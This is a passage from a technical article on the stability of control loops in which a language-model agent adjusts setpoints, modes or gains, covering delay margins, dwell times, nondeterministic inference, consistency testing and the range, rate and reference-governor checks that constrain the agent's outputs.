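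The wait for the next call adds to the agent's delay, as it does to reaction time. If the agent is called every 60 seconds and takes 40 seconds to respond, the average delay is 70 seconds, because the wait averages 30 seconds. If we treat the delay as constant at that average, a loop with a 60-degree phase margin before the delay is included must cross over below 0.015 radians per second to stay stable. One oscillation at that frequency takes seven minutes.

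Stronger corrections sharply reduce the delay a loop can tolerate. In Lessard's worked example, multiplying the controller's gain by ten raises the crossover frequency from 0.5 to 5 radians a second and lowers the phase margin from about 100 to 85 degrees. The delay margin falls from 3.49 seconds to 0.296. If corrections are so weak that every swing comes back around the loop smaller, there is no crossover frequency, and no constant delay can destabilise the loop. The course notes give an example whose gain never exceeds one half. A loop that weak controls poorly, removing only a third of a lasting disturbance.

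Lessard's formula and the 60 degrees from *Process Control* both apply to loops that are linear and don't change over time. An agent's response time varies between calls, and some loops that tolerate every constant delay up to a certain length become unstable when the delay varies within the same range. An agent may also react twice as strongly to one reading as to a similar one. The delay margin can rule out a placement that is clearly too slow, but a loop with a delay just inside the margin may still be unstable.

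For a conventional controller with a good mathematical model, the calculation can be very accurate. *Stability Analysis and Data-Driven State Estimation for Generalized Persidskii Systems* (2026) describes an electric motor drive in which the researchers raised the delay step by step from 5 to 20 milliseconds. A controller that relied on a black-box prediction model lost stability at about 14 milliseconds. Another, which used a model that the researchers had constrained so that they could prove its stability, remained stable until about 18 milliseconds, close to the predicted limit of 18.2. The constraint increased the model's prediction error by 4.7%.

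### Why the layers need different speeds

Skogestad's rule of thumb keeps neighbouring layers a factor of 4 to 10 apart. He derives the 4 from two idealised loops, where *τ*<sub>1</sub> is the time constant of the upper loop and *τ*<sub>2</sub> that of the lower one. Together they behave according to the solutions *s* of

*τ*<sub>1</sub>*τ*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sup>2</sup> + *τ*<sub>1</sub>*s* + 1 = 0

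Errors fade smoothly if both solutions are real, which happens exactly when *τ*<sub>1</sub>/*τ*<sub>2</sub> is at least 4. Otherwise, the solutions are complex and errors oscillate as they fade.

A ratio of 3 would not destabilise this idealised pair, and its overshoot would stay below half a percent. Real plants need a larger ratio because the loops' speeds change. When a valve loses some of its effect, the lower loop slows down, and Skogestad notes that its time constant acts as an additional delay for the upper loop. When the process responds more strongly to the upper loop, that loop speeds up. Both changes reduce the ratio. A ratio that starts at 10 will still be 5 if the lower loop becomes half as fast.

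Too much separation between layers is also a problem in a plant with many layers. If each layer is 10 times slower than the one below it, the third layer above a one-second loop has a time constant of 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

*Five Rules*, a teaching sheet for process control, recommends a factor of at least five between the timescales of cascaded loops. It also recommends that the controller's computing time be less than a fifth of the process's dead time (the wait before it starts to respond) or time constant. An agent that takes 40 seconds to compute a decision would therefore need a process where that time is more than 200 seconds, so by this rule it could help run a large tank but not a pump.

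Singular perturbation theory, the mathematics behind layered control, describes how a system behaves as the ratio *ε* = *τ*<sub>2</sub>/*τ*<sub>1</sub> shrinks towards zero. Suppose the inner loop settles exponentially at any fixed setpoint, and the upper layer would be stable if the inner loop settled instantly. Then, if the equations are smooth enough, the combined system is provably stable whenever *ε* is below some positive threshold.

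Skogestad's factors of 4 to 10 correspond to *ε* between 0.25 and 0.1. The theorem doesn't show that the threshold lies in that range, so an engineer has to calculate it for each plant. The smoothness condition is also hard to defend for a language model, which may give a different answer when one digit of the prompt changes.

The upper loop has to be slow compared with the agent's delay as well as with the inner loop. For example, an inner loop with a time constant of 5 seconds and an upper loop tuned to 20 seconds satisfy the factor of 4. But the upper loop's delay margin is about 27 seconds by Lessard's formula, so if an agent takes over that loop and its decisions arrive 40 seconds late, the loop becomes unstable.

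### Leaving enough time between switches

Some agents also choose which controller runs, for instance one that saves energy or one that returns the plant to its target quickly. Switching between two controllers can make the plant unstable even if each controller is stable alone. A stable controller may let an error grow for a while before shrinking it. If the agent switches at the wrong moments, the plant goes through only the phases in which the error grows.

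The usual safeguard is a dwell time, a minimum or average time between switches. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, calculate how delay lengthens it. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function *V*, a number that measures how far the plant is from its target and reaches zero only there. Each controller has its own *V*. While one controller runs, *V* shrinks at a rate of at least *γ*, less a penalty *β* for each second of delay. At a switch, the plant's distance from the target has to be measured with the next controller's *V*, which may be larger by a factor of up to *ν*. For a longest total delay *τ̄*, the plant is stable if the average time between switches satisfies

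*τ*<sub>a</sub> > ln *ν* / (*γ* − *β* *τ̄*)

In other words, *V* has to shrink between switches by more than it can jump at a switch. With invented constants *γ* = 0.1 per second, *β* = 0.002 and *ν* = 2, the formula gives:

| Longest delay | Remaining decay rate | Average time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 | more than 7 s |
| 20 s | 0.06 | more than 12 s |
| 45 s | 0.01 | more than 69 s |
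| 50 s | 0 | no guarantee at any interval |

Increasing the delay from 20 to 45 seconds makes the required interval between switches six times as long. Because the formula uses the longest delay, an agent that usually takes 20 seconds and occasionally 45 has to wait as if it always took 45. A timeout that discards late answers can therefore allow more frequent switching. The condition applies to the average interval, so a few switches in quick succession are acceptable if a long enough pause follows.

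Eslami and Yu point out that an agent can switch too often if it always chooses the controller that looks best at the moment. As an example, they asked a small language model, gemma3:1b, for a rule to choose between two stable controllers. It proposed a single threshold of 0.55 on one of the plant's variables. They report that the variable kept crossing the threshold and that the rapid switching made the plant unstable.

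This simulation is weak evidence for the danger, although the danger is real in general. Solving the printed equations from the stated starting point gives a single crossing, after which the plant settles at zero. The printed tracking controller has no term for the target it is supposed to track, and a simulation that included one could behave differently.

In their other simulation, the agent switched between two arrangements of the control software, one of which adds an estimator, a component that infers the plant's state from its measurements. The plant's error grew much more when each arrangement stayed active for eight steps than when the agent switched at every step. A longer dwell time helps only if the plant is stable under every arrangement.

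### One stability budget for everything the agent changes

An agent may also retune controllers, revise goals and rearrange software while the plant runs. Eslami and Yu prove that these activities all draw on the same decay rate. Under their assumptions, the plant is stable if

*γ* > *L*<sub>θ</sub>*ρ* + *L*<sub>d</sub>*η* + *β* *τ̄* + ln *ν*<sub>σ</sub>/*τ*<sub>a,σ</sub> + ln *ν*<sub>c</sub>/*τ*<sub>a,c</sub>

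Here *ρ* and *η* are the fastest rates at which the agent changes the controller's parameters and the design. *L*<sub>θ</sub> and *L*<sub>d</sub> measure how much each kind of change disturbs *V*. The last two terms repeat the dwell-time calculation, one for switches between controllers and the other for changes to the software's structure. The table allocates a hypothetical budget of *γ* = 0.1.

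| Term | What the agent does | Invented example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*<sub>θ</sub>*ρ* | Adaptation: retunes a controller's gains | Slow retuning | 0.010 |
| *L*<sub>d</sub>*η* | Design changes: gradually revises the goal | Slow revision | 0.005 |
| *β* *τ̄* | Delay: reasons, calls tools, waits for data | 20 s in total | 0.040 |
| ln *ν*<sub>σ</sub>/*τ*<sub>a,σ</sub> | Switching: changes to another controller | Factor 2, every 30 s | 0.023 |
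| ln *ν*<sub>c</sub>/*τ*<sub>a,c</sub> | Reconfiguration: adds or removes a component | Factor 10, every 10 min | 0.004 |
| | **Total** | | **0.082** |

This agent is within its budget. If an extra tool call lengthens the delay to 30 seconds, the total rises to 0.102 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the controllers are unchanged. Switching once a minute instead of every 30 seconds brings the total back to 0.090.

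Because the terms add up, it is risky to approve each feature of an agent separately. One team might test the retuning, another the switching and a third the tool calls, and each feature could pass alone while the combination fails. Eslami and Yu make the same point about plants with several agents, where no single agent may know all the terms. Someone has to check the total against the stability limit for the whole plant.

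The delay term is the sum of the times needed to compute the control action, update parameters, call tools, decide on a switch, reconfigure the software and revise the goal. If the software does some of these in parallel, the sum overstates the delay, which makes the calculation conservative.

### Treating the agent as a faulty network

Control engineers have long had to run plants over networks that deliver measurements late or lose them. Du and Chan argue that a language model acting as supervisor causes mostly the same faults, so engineers can reuse the existing analysis. They match the model's faults to network faults as follows:

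| Fault in the language model | Equivalent network fault | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delayed signal | Stability analysis with delays |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost message; the last setting stays in force | Random models of lost messages |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Corrupted message that the receiver accepts | Analysis of bounded disturbances |
| Numbers written as tokens | Rounded signal | Analysis of rounding (quantisation) |
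| Calls at irregular times | Irregular sampling | Event-triggered control |
| Limits on the rate of calls | Limited network capacity | Scheduling |

The match between a network and a language model is good for late and lost answers, because a plant waiting for a setpoint behaves the same whichever caused the wait. The match is poorer for wrong answers, because network noise rarely produces a well-formed, plausible setpoint for a situation that doesn't exist. A checksum would catch a corrupted message but can't detect that a model has misread an alarm. Du and Chan treat wrong answers separately, as disturbances.

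For this they use input-to-state stability. A system has this property if the effect of its starting state fades and a limited disturbance can cause only a limited error. A simple example is a plant with d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *w*, where the disturbance *w* never exceeds *W* in size. Its error satisfies

|*x*(*t*)| ≤ e<sup>−*at*</sup> |*x*(0)| + *W*/*a*

With *a* = 0.5 per second and *W* = 1, the starting error fades within several seconds, and the plant then stays within 2 units of its target.

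Du and Chan write the model's answer as *θ* = *θ*\* + *δ*, where *θ*\* is the ideal setting and *δ* is the model's error. They assume that large errors are rare, with a known limit on the probability that an error exceeds any given size. They also assume that the fast controller's command changes by at most *L*<sub>κ</sub> for each unit of change in *θ*, so an error *δ* changes the command by at most *L*<sub>κ</sub>|*δ*|. If the loop with ideal settings is input-to-state stable, the real loop should end up within a band around its target. The band widens with larger model errors and longer gaps between calls.

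In cruise control, for example, a set speed that is 2 m/s too high makes the car go about 2 m/s too fast but doesn't make it unstable. The car may still be going too fast for the bend ahead. Stability keeps the error within a band, so an engineer has to check separately that the whole band is safe.

### The missing bounds

Du and Chan rightly call their argument "a design template, not a theorem", because it needs a bound on the model's error that, by their own account, nobody has established for language models in general. A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, so its token probabilities don't give its true error rate. Du and Chan see promise in conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate how often a new answer will fall outside a stated range, but it doesn't yet provide the uniform bound that the template needs. They also find almost no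 stability proofs for loops with language models, and no benchmark that scores whether such a loop stays stable when the model errs.

A further problem arises when the bound on a model's error holds only with high probability. If the error stays within the bound in 99.9% of calls, then at one call a minute it will exceed the bound about 1.4 times a day. The basic guarantee of input-to-state stability depends on the largest disturbance ever applied, so it provides little assurance for a plant that runs for months.

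Engineers can limit the error in a numerical setting by restricting its range. If the agent can choose only set speeds between 25 and 30 m/s, and the ideal speed is also in that range, the error can't exceed 5 m/s, whatever the model outputs. This doesn't help when fog makes every speed in the range unsafe. It also doesn't stop the agent from jumping between 25 and 30 m/s at every call, so the restrictions also have to cover the rate of change and the time between switches.

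Eslami and Yu's budget has the same weakness as the template. Its constants describe how strongly the agent's changes and delays disturb the plant, and they concede that these constants may be hard to verify for language models. Their framework also leaves out misinterpretation, such as an agent misunderstanding an instruction and switching to the wrong mode. With invented constants, the budget shows which changes trade off against each other, but it can't certify an actual plant until somebody has measured or enforced each term.

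Both sets of conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that violates them may still be stable. For example, if two controllers share a Lyapunov function that shrinks under both, the jump factor is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent can switch between them at any rate. An engineer who analyses the same controllers with separate functions and a jump factor of 2 would conclude that switches must be at least 7 seconds apart. A failed test can therefore mean that the plant is unstable or that the analysis is too conservative, and only further analysis or experiments can show which.

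Berezansky and Braverman's stricter limit requires much less information, at least for an agent that adjusts one setpoint. Conventional software can cap the agent's correction at the permitted fraction of the observed error and reject any correction in the wrong direction. For data up to three periods old, the fraction is 0.105, so a 4-degree error would allow a correction of at most 0.42 degrees per period. The engineer has to know how strongly the product responds to the setpoint, that the inner loop settles within a period, and how old the data can get, but not how the model reached its answer.

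## Measuring and limiting variation in the agent's output

An agent that receives the same readings twice may choose two different setpoints. If the inner loop settles between calls, as the heater does in the earlier example, it has time to reach each setpoint, so any variation in the agent's choices affects the plant. Capping each correction limits the damage but doesn't show how large the variation is or what causes it. An engineer needs to know both, because a remedy for one cause may not work on another.

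### Four sources of variation

Random sampling is the best-known source. The software draws each token at random, using probabilities calculated from the model's scores *z*:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*</sup>

where *T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two setpoints are in play, with "80" scoring 2 and "85" scoring 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks 80 in 73% of calls. At 0.2 it picks 80 in 99.3% of calls, and at zero it always takes the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding.

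Customers of hosted models often can no longer choose greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. According to an error message quoted by a user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, OpenAI's interface accepts only the default value of 1. A seed, a number that fixes the random draws, used to be the alternative, but a user in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated it in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Where seeds still work, Microsoft warns that some variation is common even with the same seed and reported system configuration.

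Server load is a less obvious source of variation. It changes how the hardware rounds numbers, which can change the answer even at temperature zero.

The model or the prompt can also change without anyone at the plant noticing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its results because requests for it had started going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes gpt-5.6 as an alias that routes to gpt-5.6-sol, and an alias can later point to a different model. A guide OpenAI first published in 2023 describes a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company updates the model's weights or its servers, perhaps a few times a year. The prompt can change when someone rewords an instruction, or when a new sensor driver sends "60" where the old one sent "60.0".

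Finally, the agent may react strongly to small differences in its input. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tests small models on the same 2,365 multiple-choice questions under 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples. Accuracy varied by 26 percentage points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 2 points for another with 1.5 billion.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

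Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. It loses the other two 4s in the same way, so the total is 1,000. If one core adds the first pair while another adds the second, the first gets 1,000 after rounding and the second gets 8. Their total of 1,008 then rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,012.

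A language model performs a huge number of such sums. The server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the batch size determines how the graphics processor (GPU) divides up the sums. The GPU splits each sum among several cores when the batch is small, to keep them all busy, but can give each core whole sums when the batch is large. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times.

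The difference is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost the same score, it can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers can end up completely different.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies changing batch sizes as the main cause of this nondeterminism. A common explanation had been that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. If so, repeating a calculation should give varying results, but the company's researchers ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The server as a whole also gives the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests. A single customer sees variation because the other customers' requests keep changing,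 which changes the batch size.

A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 distinct answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" over 1,000 runs at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

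An answer of ten tokens to that prompt would have been the same every time. A deliberative agent may write thousands of tokens before it reaches its setpoint, and any near-tie between candidate tokens along the way can change the reasoning that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this effect in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens led to different chains of thought. Changing the number or version of the GPUs also changed the answers.

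### What repeatable inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The two main open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable output as an option. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* also describe repeatable random draws with a fixed seed, so an operator who runs the software can get repeatable answers at any temperature. vLLM still labels its option as beta and lists the models on which it has been validated.

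*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw token scores that these programs produce when the same text goes through the server in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, which is on vLLM's list, the scores matched in every comparison when vLLM's batch-invariant option was on. With Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on the list, every configuration of both programs had mismatches in every kind of test. In one vLLM configuration, only 193 of 296 comparisons between batch sizes matched. Requiring identical scores is stricter than a control engineer needs, since slightly different scores often lead to the same token.

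The slowdown varies widely. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures vLLM's option on a large model and proposes a method with less overhead that pads every batch to the same size. *LLM-42* (2026) examines a server where only one request needs to be repeatable, and *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system with a fixed software stack and custom kernels.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Normal | Repeatable |
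|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers on one GPU | 26 s | 55 s, or 42 s with a better attention kernel |
| Zhao and colleagues | One token for each of 32 requests, vLLM's option | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, with padded batches | 19.4 ms | 32.6 ms |
| *LLM-42* | Output of 11 requests, one of them repeatable | 100% | 44% |
| *EigenAI* | Response time | 100% | About 102% |

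At the speeds in the second row, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take 265 seconds instead of 58. The agent would no longer fit into a two-minute cycle, so the engineer has to choose between repeatable output and a cycle that short. *EigenAI*'s figure suggests that the slowdown can be much smaller, but it comes from different hardware, kernels and models.

A plant with its own server may not need special kernels, because the batch size is always one if the agent is the only user and makes one call at a time. Caching can still cause differences. Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt starts the same way, which suits an agent that sends the same instructions every minute. Qin and colleagues found that in vLLM's normal mode, scores computed with and without this reuse matched in only 3 of 14 comparisons for each model. The engineer can switch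 the cache off, but each answer will then start more slowly.

None of these methods ensures that answers stay the same from one machine to another. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of GPU type, kernel version and number format from their guarantee. If the server fails and one with a different type of GPU takes over, the agent may start choosing different setpoints.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong every time

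Qin and colleagues point out that software that always outputs zero is deterministic. Faults are easier to reproduce and investigate in a repeatable agent, but the agent can make the same mistake on every call.

Kelly and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants, and asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The table shows the best model and two weaker ones.

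| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three figures are almost equal. When it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong on every try, so asking again would hardly help. GPT-6 Luna's failures are much less consistent. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

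Reducing a model's reasoning effort can lower its consistency more than its accuracy. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on a single try fell by 3 points, but its score on all 16 answers fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. The older GPT-6 Astra's score on all 16 answers fell by only 2.5 points. An engineer who lowers the effort setting to meet a deadline therefore has to measure consistency again at the new setting.

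These percentages are not error rates for choosing setpoints, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models were right on all 16 answers in 83% to 97% of groups. An agent therefore avoids the worst of the problem if it receives its readings as numbers instead of reading gauges through a camera.

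### Repeatable answers can jump

Suppose the product in the earlier example settles 20 degrees below the heater's temperature and should be at 60 °C. An agent sets the heater to 83 °C whenever the product reads 60.0 or less and to 78 °C whenever it reads 60.1 or more, so it always gives the same answer to the same reading. With the heater at 83, the product settles at 63. The agent then chooses 78, the product falls to 58, and the agent chooses 83 again. The product keeps swinging by 5 degrees at every call, although a steady setpoint of 80 would hold it at 60.

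The swing occurs because the agent exceeds the stability limit from the previous section, which requires the correction to be less than twice the error when the data is fresh. This agent changes its setpoint by 5 degrees when the reading changes by 0.1, a local factor of 50. The jump is never larger than 5 degrees, so the swings don't grow, but they don't fade either. Batch-invariant kernels would only make them more regular.

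Language models do have such edges. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups, a set of four closely matched spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in only 11 of 324 attempts combined. Nobody could have predicted the failures on that variant from the results on the other three.

### A thermostat written in English

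In a simulation from December 2025, researchers wrote a thermostat's rule in plain English and had a language model on an ordinary desktop computer apply it. The target was 150 °C with a tolerance of 10 degrees. At each step, the prompt gave the oven's temperature and the previous command. The model had to turn the heater on if the oven was too cold, turn it off if the oven was too hot, and otherwise repeat the previous command. It used greedy decoding and was limited to one output token, which had to be a 0 or a 1. If it produced anything else, the software tried again and eventually fell back on a conventional version of the rule.

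In the main run, the model agreed with the conventional thermostat at every step, and both switched the heater 20 times. Adding noise to the temperature readings raised the number of switches to only 21.

The researchers then removed the instruction to repeat the previous command, which left a single threshold at 150 °C. The oven spent 92% of the time within tolerance instead of 70%, but the heater switched 58 times instead of 20, and rapid switching, or chatter, wears out equipment. The model was following the new rule. The chatter came from the rule's single threshold, so better repeatability would not have reduced it.

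The researchers call their controller deterministic and attribute this to greedy decoding, the one-token answer and the exact thresholds in the prompt. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but the batch-size finding implies that the same model on a shared server could still produce different scores as the load changes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that this applies to servers running on CPUs as well as GPUs. A desktop computer that handles one call at a time avoids the problem because its batch size never changes, so the result depends on the installation as well as the prompt.

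Limiting the answer to one token gives more protection than the temperature setting. There is no earlier reasoning that could diverge, so a rounding difference can change the command only if 0 and 1 have nearly equal scores. An agent that reasons before giving its one-token answer loses this protection.

Matching a conventional thermostat over one run also shows correctness more than repeatability. Testing repeatability would require sending identical prompts many times. A rule this exact can run as ordinary code in microseconds, so the experiment is more useful as evidence that a narrow output format and a memory of the last command can keep a language model orderly on a slow plant.

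### Replaying logged states

An engineer can measure the agent's variation without touching the plant, by sending it situations from the log again.

1. Save the complete prompt for each call, including tool results, together with the model's exact version and settings. Select quiet periods, disturbances, faults and readings close to limits.
2. Send each saved prompt 20 times without changes, spread over several days so that the load on the server varies. The spread of the setpoints shows the combined effect of sampling and numerical differences.
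3. Make 20 copies of each prompt and shift every reading by a random amount within the sensor's stated accuracy. Also make harmless changes in format, such as the number of decimals or the order of the readings. Any additional spread comes from sensitivity to the input.
4. Record every setpoint, not just the average and standard deviation. If half of the answers are 78 and half are 83, the average is a setpoint that the agent never chose.
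5. Compare the largest jump with what the inner loop and the product can tolerate.

The invented results below are for the heater, whose shutdown system trips at 95 °C.

| Logged state | Setpoints from identical prompts | Setpoints from shifted readings |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | 80 every time | 80 to 80.5 |
| Product close to 60 °C | 83 every time | 83 eleven times, 78 nine times |
| One sensor has failed | 70 to 90 | 70 to 92 |

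The agent's output is acceptably consistent in steady operation. Near 60 °C, repeating the same prompt always gives the same output, but a small change in the temperature can alter it, which shows up only in the tests with shifted readings. With a failed sensor, the output varies widely even when the prompt is unchanged.

To judge the last case, suppose the heater's loop overshoots each step by 20%. A jump from 70 to 90 °C would peak at 94 °C, just below the trip point. A jump from 70 to 92 °C would peak at 96.4 °C and shut the heater down. The product's limits are often tighter than the equipment's. If the product has to stay within 2 °C of its target, the jump from 83 to 78 °C is too large.

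Twenty repeats can't reliably reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand calls. Replay also tests each decision separately, so it can find the threshold at 60 °C but not the sustained oscillation that the threshold causes. Observing the oscillation requires running the agent against a simulated plant.

The engineer should repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or hardware changes. To catch unannounced changes, the engineer can also send a dozen saved prompts every day and compare the setpoints with the recorded ones. SGLang includes a similar check, which sends a prompt in batches of different sizes and counts the distinct answers, of which there should be only one.

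### Choosing a remedy

Running a fixed version of a model on the plant's own computer prevents unannounced model changes. If the computer handles one call at a time and uses no cache, this should also prevent the numerical variation. However, the plant has to buy and maintain the hardware, and a model small enough to run on it may be less reliable. In Kelly and colleagues' results, the small, fast models were mostly the least consistent. Fixing the version also doesn't remove the model's edges, so this remedy alone would not help with the heater.

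Limiting the agent to a menu of setpoints, say 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84 °C, rules out wild numbers and makes its answers easy to compare. It also makes every change at least 2 degrees, and a tiny change in a reading can move the agent from one entry to the next. The steps should be small enough for the inner loop to absorb, and the menu should include the present setpoint. Like any restricted range, a menu still allows jumps from one end to the other.

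Voting helps when the model's errors vary from call to call. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong in at most 2.8% of cases. Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Three calls in a row take three times as long as one. Three parallel calls finish sooner, but the software must wait for at least two answers, and for the third if the first two disagree. For numerical setpoints, the median is safer than the mean because one absurd answer can't move it far.

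If an agent is fully repeatable, voting on its answers to three identical prompts is useless because the answers will all be the same. Shifting the readings in each prompt by slightly different amounts makes the vote informative. When the readings are near a point where the agent's decision changes, the answers will differ, and the software can respond by keeping the present setpoint.

A deadband is a range in which the software makes no change. It deals with edges most directly and adds no delay. In the heater example, the software could leave the setpoint alone while the product is within 3 degrees of its target. The swing between 58 and 63 °C would stop, because both temperatures are inside the band. The product might then stay 3 degrees too warm indefinitely, just as the oven with the wider band switched less often but spent less time within tolerance. The band has to be wider than the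 scatter measured in the replay test and narrower than the error the product can tolerate. If no such width exists, the agent is too erratic to choose that setpoint.

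## Choosing what the agent may change and building the checks beneath it

An agent that is too erratic to choose a heater's setpoint could still help design the heater's controller, because an engineer can test the design before it runs. Engineers must therefore decide what the agent may change as well as how often. The table lists the agent's possible outputs, starting with the one that least directly affects a running plant.

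| What the agent outputs | What engineers can prove | What limits the agent's speed |
|---|---|---|
| A controller or program, checked before use | Whatever they could prove if a person had designed it | Nothing; the agent has finished before the plant starts |
| A setpoint | The plant stays within its limits, given a stable inner loop and a good model | The deadline, and the time the inner loop needs to settle |
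| A limit or cost weight | The plant stays within fixed outer limits, as long as the optimiser still finds a solution | The same, plus the optimiser's own cycle |
| A mode or skill | The plant is stable, if each mode is stable and switches are far enough apart | The dwell time |
| An actuator command | Almost nothing about the command itself; a filter can keep the plant in a safe region | The delay margin and the hold time of the bare plant |

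Limits and cost weights are harder to judge than setpoints. A setpoint of 80 °C has an obvious meaning, but doubling the weight on energy in an MPC controller might lower the temperature by one degree or by ten. A new limit can also leave the optimiser without a solution, for example if the agent lowers a tank's maximum level to 80% when the tank is 85% full.

A skill, such as a robot's routine for picking up a cup, works only from certain starting positions. Du and Chan describe how the robot system SayCan scores the skills that a language model proposes and runs only those that look feasible in the current state. The score comes from a learned model, so it reduces bad choices but doesn't prove that the skills it lets through are safe.

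Eslami and Yu suggest using hysteresis to keep mode switches apart. The software switches to one mode when a decision score rises above *h* and to the other when it falls below −*h*. If the score changes by at most *M* per second, switches are at least 2*h*/*M* seconds apart. A language model's score can jump between calls, so a timer that blocks early switches is safer.

### Deliberating first and then leaving the loop

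In *Numbers Beat Words*, Shu, Chen and Li (2026) had a language model tune two PI controllers and then removed the model from the loop. The controllers ran a simulated plant of four connected tanks fed by two pumps. They had to raise the level in one of the lower tanks while lowering it in the other, although each pump affects both levels. The model received a summary of those effects and proposed four gains. The simulator ran the plant for 400 simulated seconds and returned a cost that combined the tracking error with a penalty for moving the pumps. After 18 trials, the researchers kept the best gains.

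The model, Qwen3-14B, ran on a single workstation. The 18 trials would have taken two hours on physical tanks, plus the model's response time.

| Method | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No control | 22.7 |
| Standard tuning of each loop separately | 28.6 |
| Language model without information about the plant | 29.7 |
| Language model with the summary | 16.9 |
| The same, then refined by a numerical optimiser | 12.0 |
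| Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, refined in the same way | 11.1 |

The last method is decades old and calculates the gains from one recorded experiment on the plant, without a language model. Shu and colleagues also tried the language model on a simpler plant, a single-loop chemical reactor, where its tracking error was about 50% higher than with standard tuning.

All ten runs with the summary gave similar costs, partly because the prompt contained an example of the answer format in which one loop's gain was 25 times the other's. The researchers first took the similarity as evidence that the model had reasoned its way to the same structure each time. When they replaced the example with one that had equal gains, the ratios in the answers fell to between 1 and 4. The average cost improved to 13.9, and the spread between runs grew from 0.2 to 1.7.

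An engineer still has to verify the result. Shu and colleagues used a simulation without noise and did not calculate stability margins. Someone would have to calculate them before using the gains on a real plant, but this is routine for a PI controller with fixed gains. For model-written programs, Du and Chan describe systems such as Agents4PLC that include formal verification in the generation loop, so that the model can correct code that fails.

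A controller designed this way can't use the agent's judgement when something unexpected happens later. If the plant needs that judgement while it runs, fast conventional software has to check what the agent sends.

### Range and rate limits

The simplest check forces the requested setpoint *r* into a fixed range and limits how fast the applied setpoint *v* may move:

*v*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub>, and |*v*<sub>new</sub> − *v*<sub>old</sub>| ≤ *R* Δ*t*

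With *R* at 2 °C a minute, a heater's setpoint takes ten minutes to rise from 70 to 90 °C, and a later answer can still reverse the change. The check takes microseconds and needs no model of the plant.

It also ignores the state of the plant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no permitted command can save it. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at the moment, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a controller can keep it that way. For a car at distance *d* from an obstacle, with closing speed *c* and braking deceleration *a*, the safe set is

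*d* ≥ *c*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*)

For the car in the earlier example, that distance is 15 metres. At 14 metres, the car is still in the constraint set but has left the safe set.

### The reference governor

A reference governor sits between the agent and the inner loop and adjusts each setpoint. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014) defines its task as keeping the applied setpoint as close as possible to the requested one without ever breaking a constraint. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, give the classical rule:

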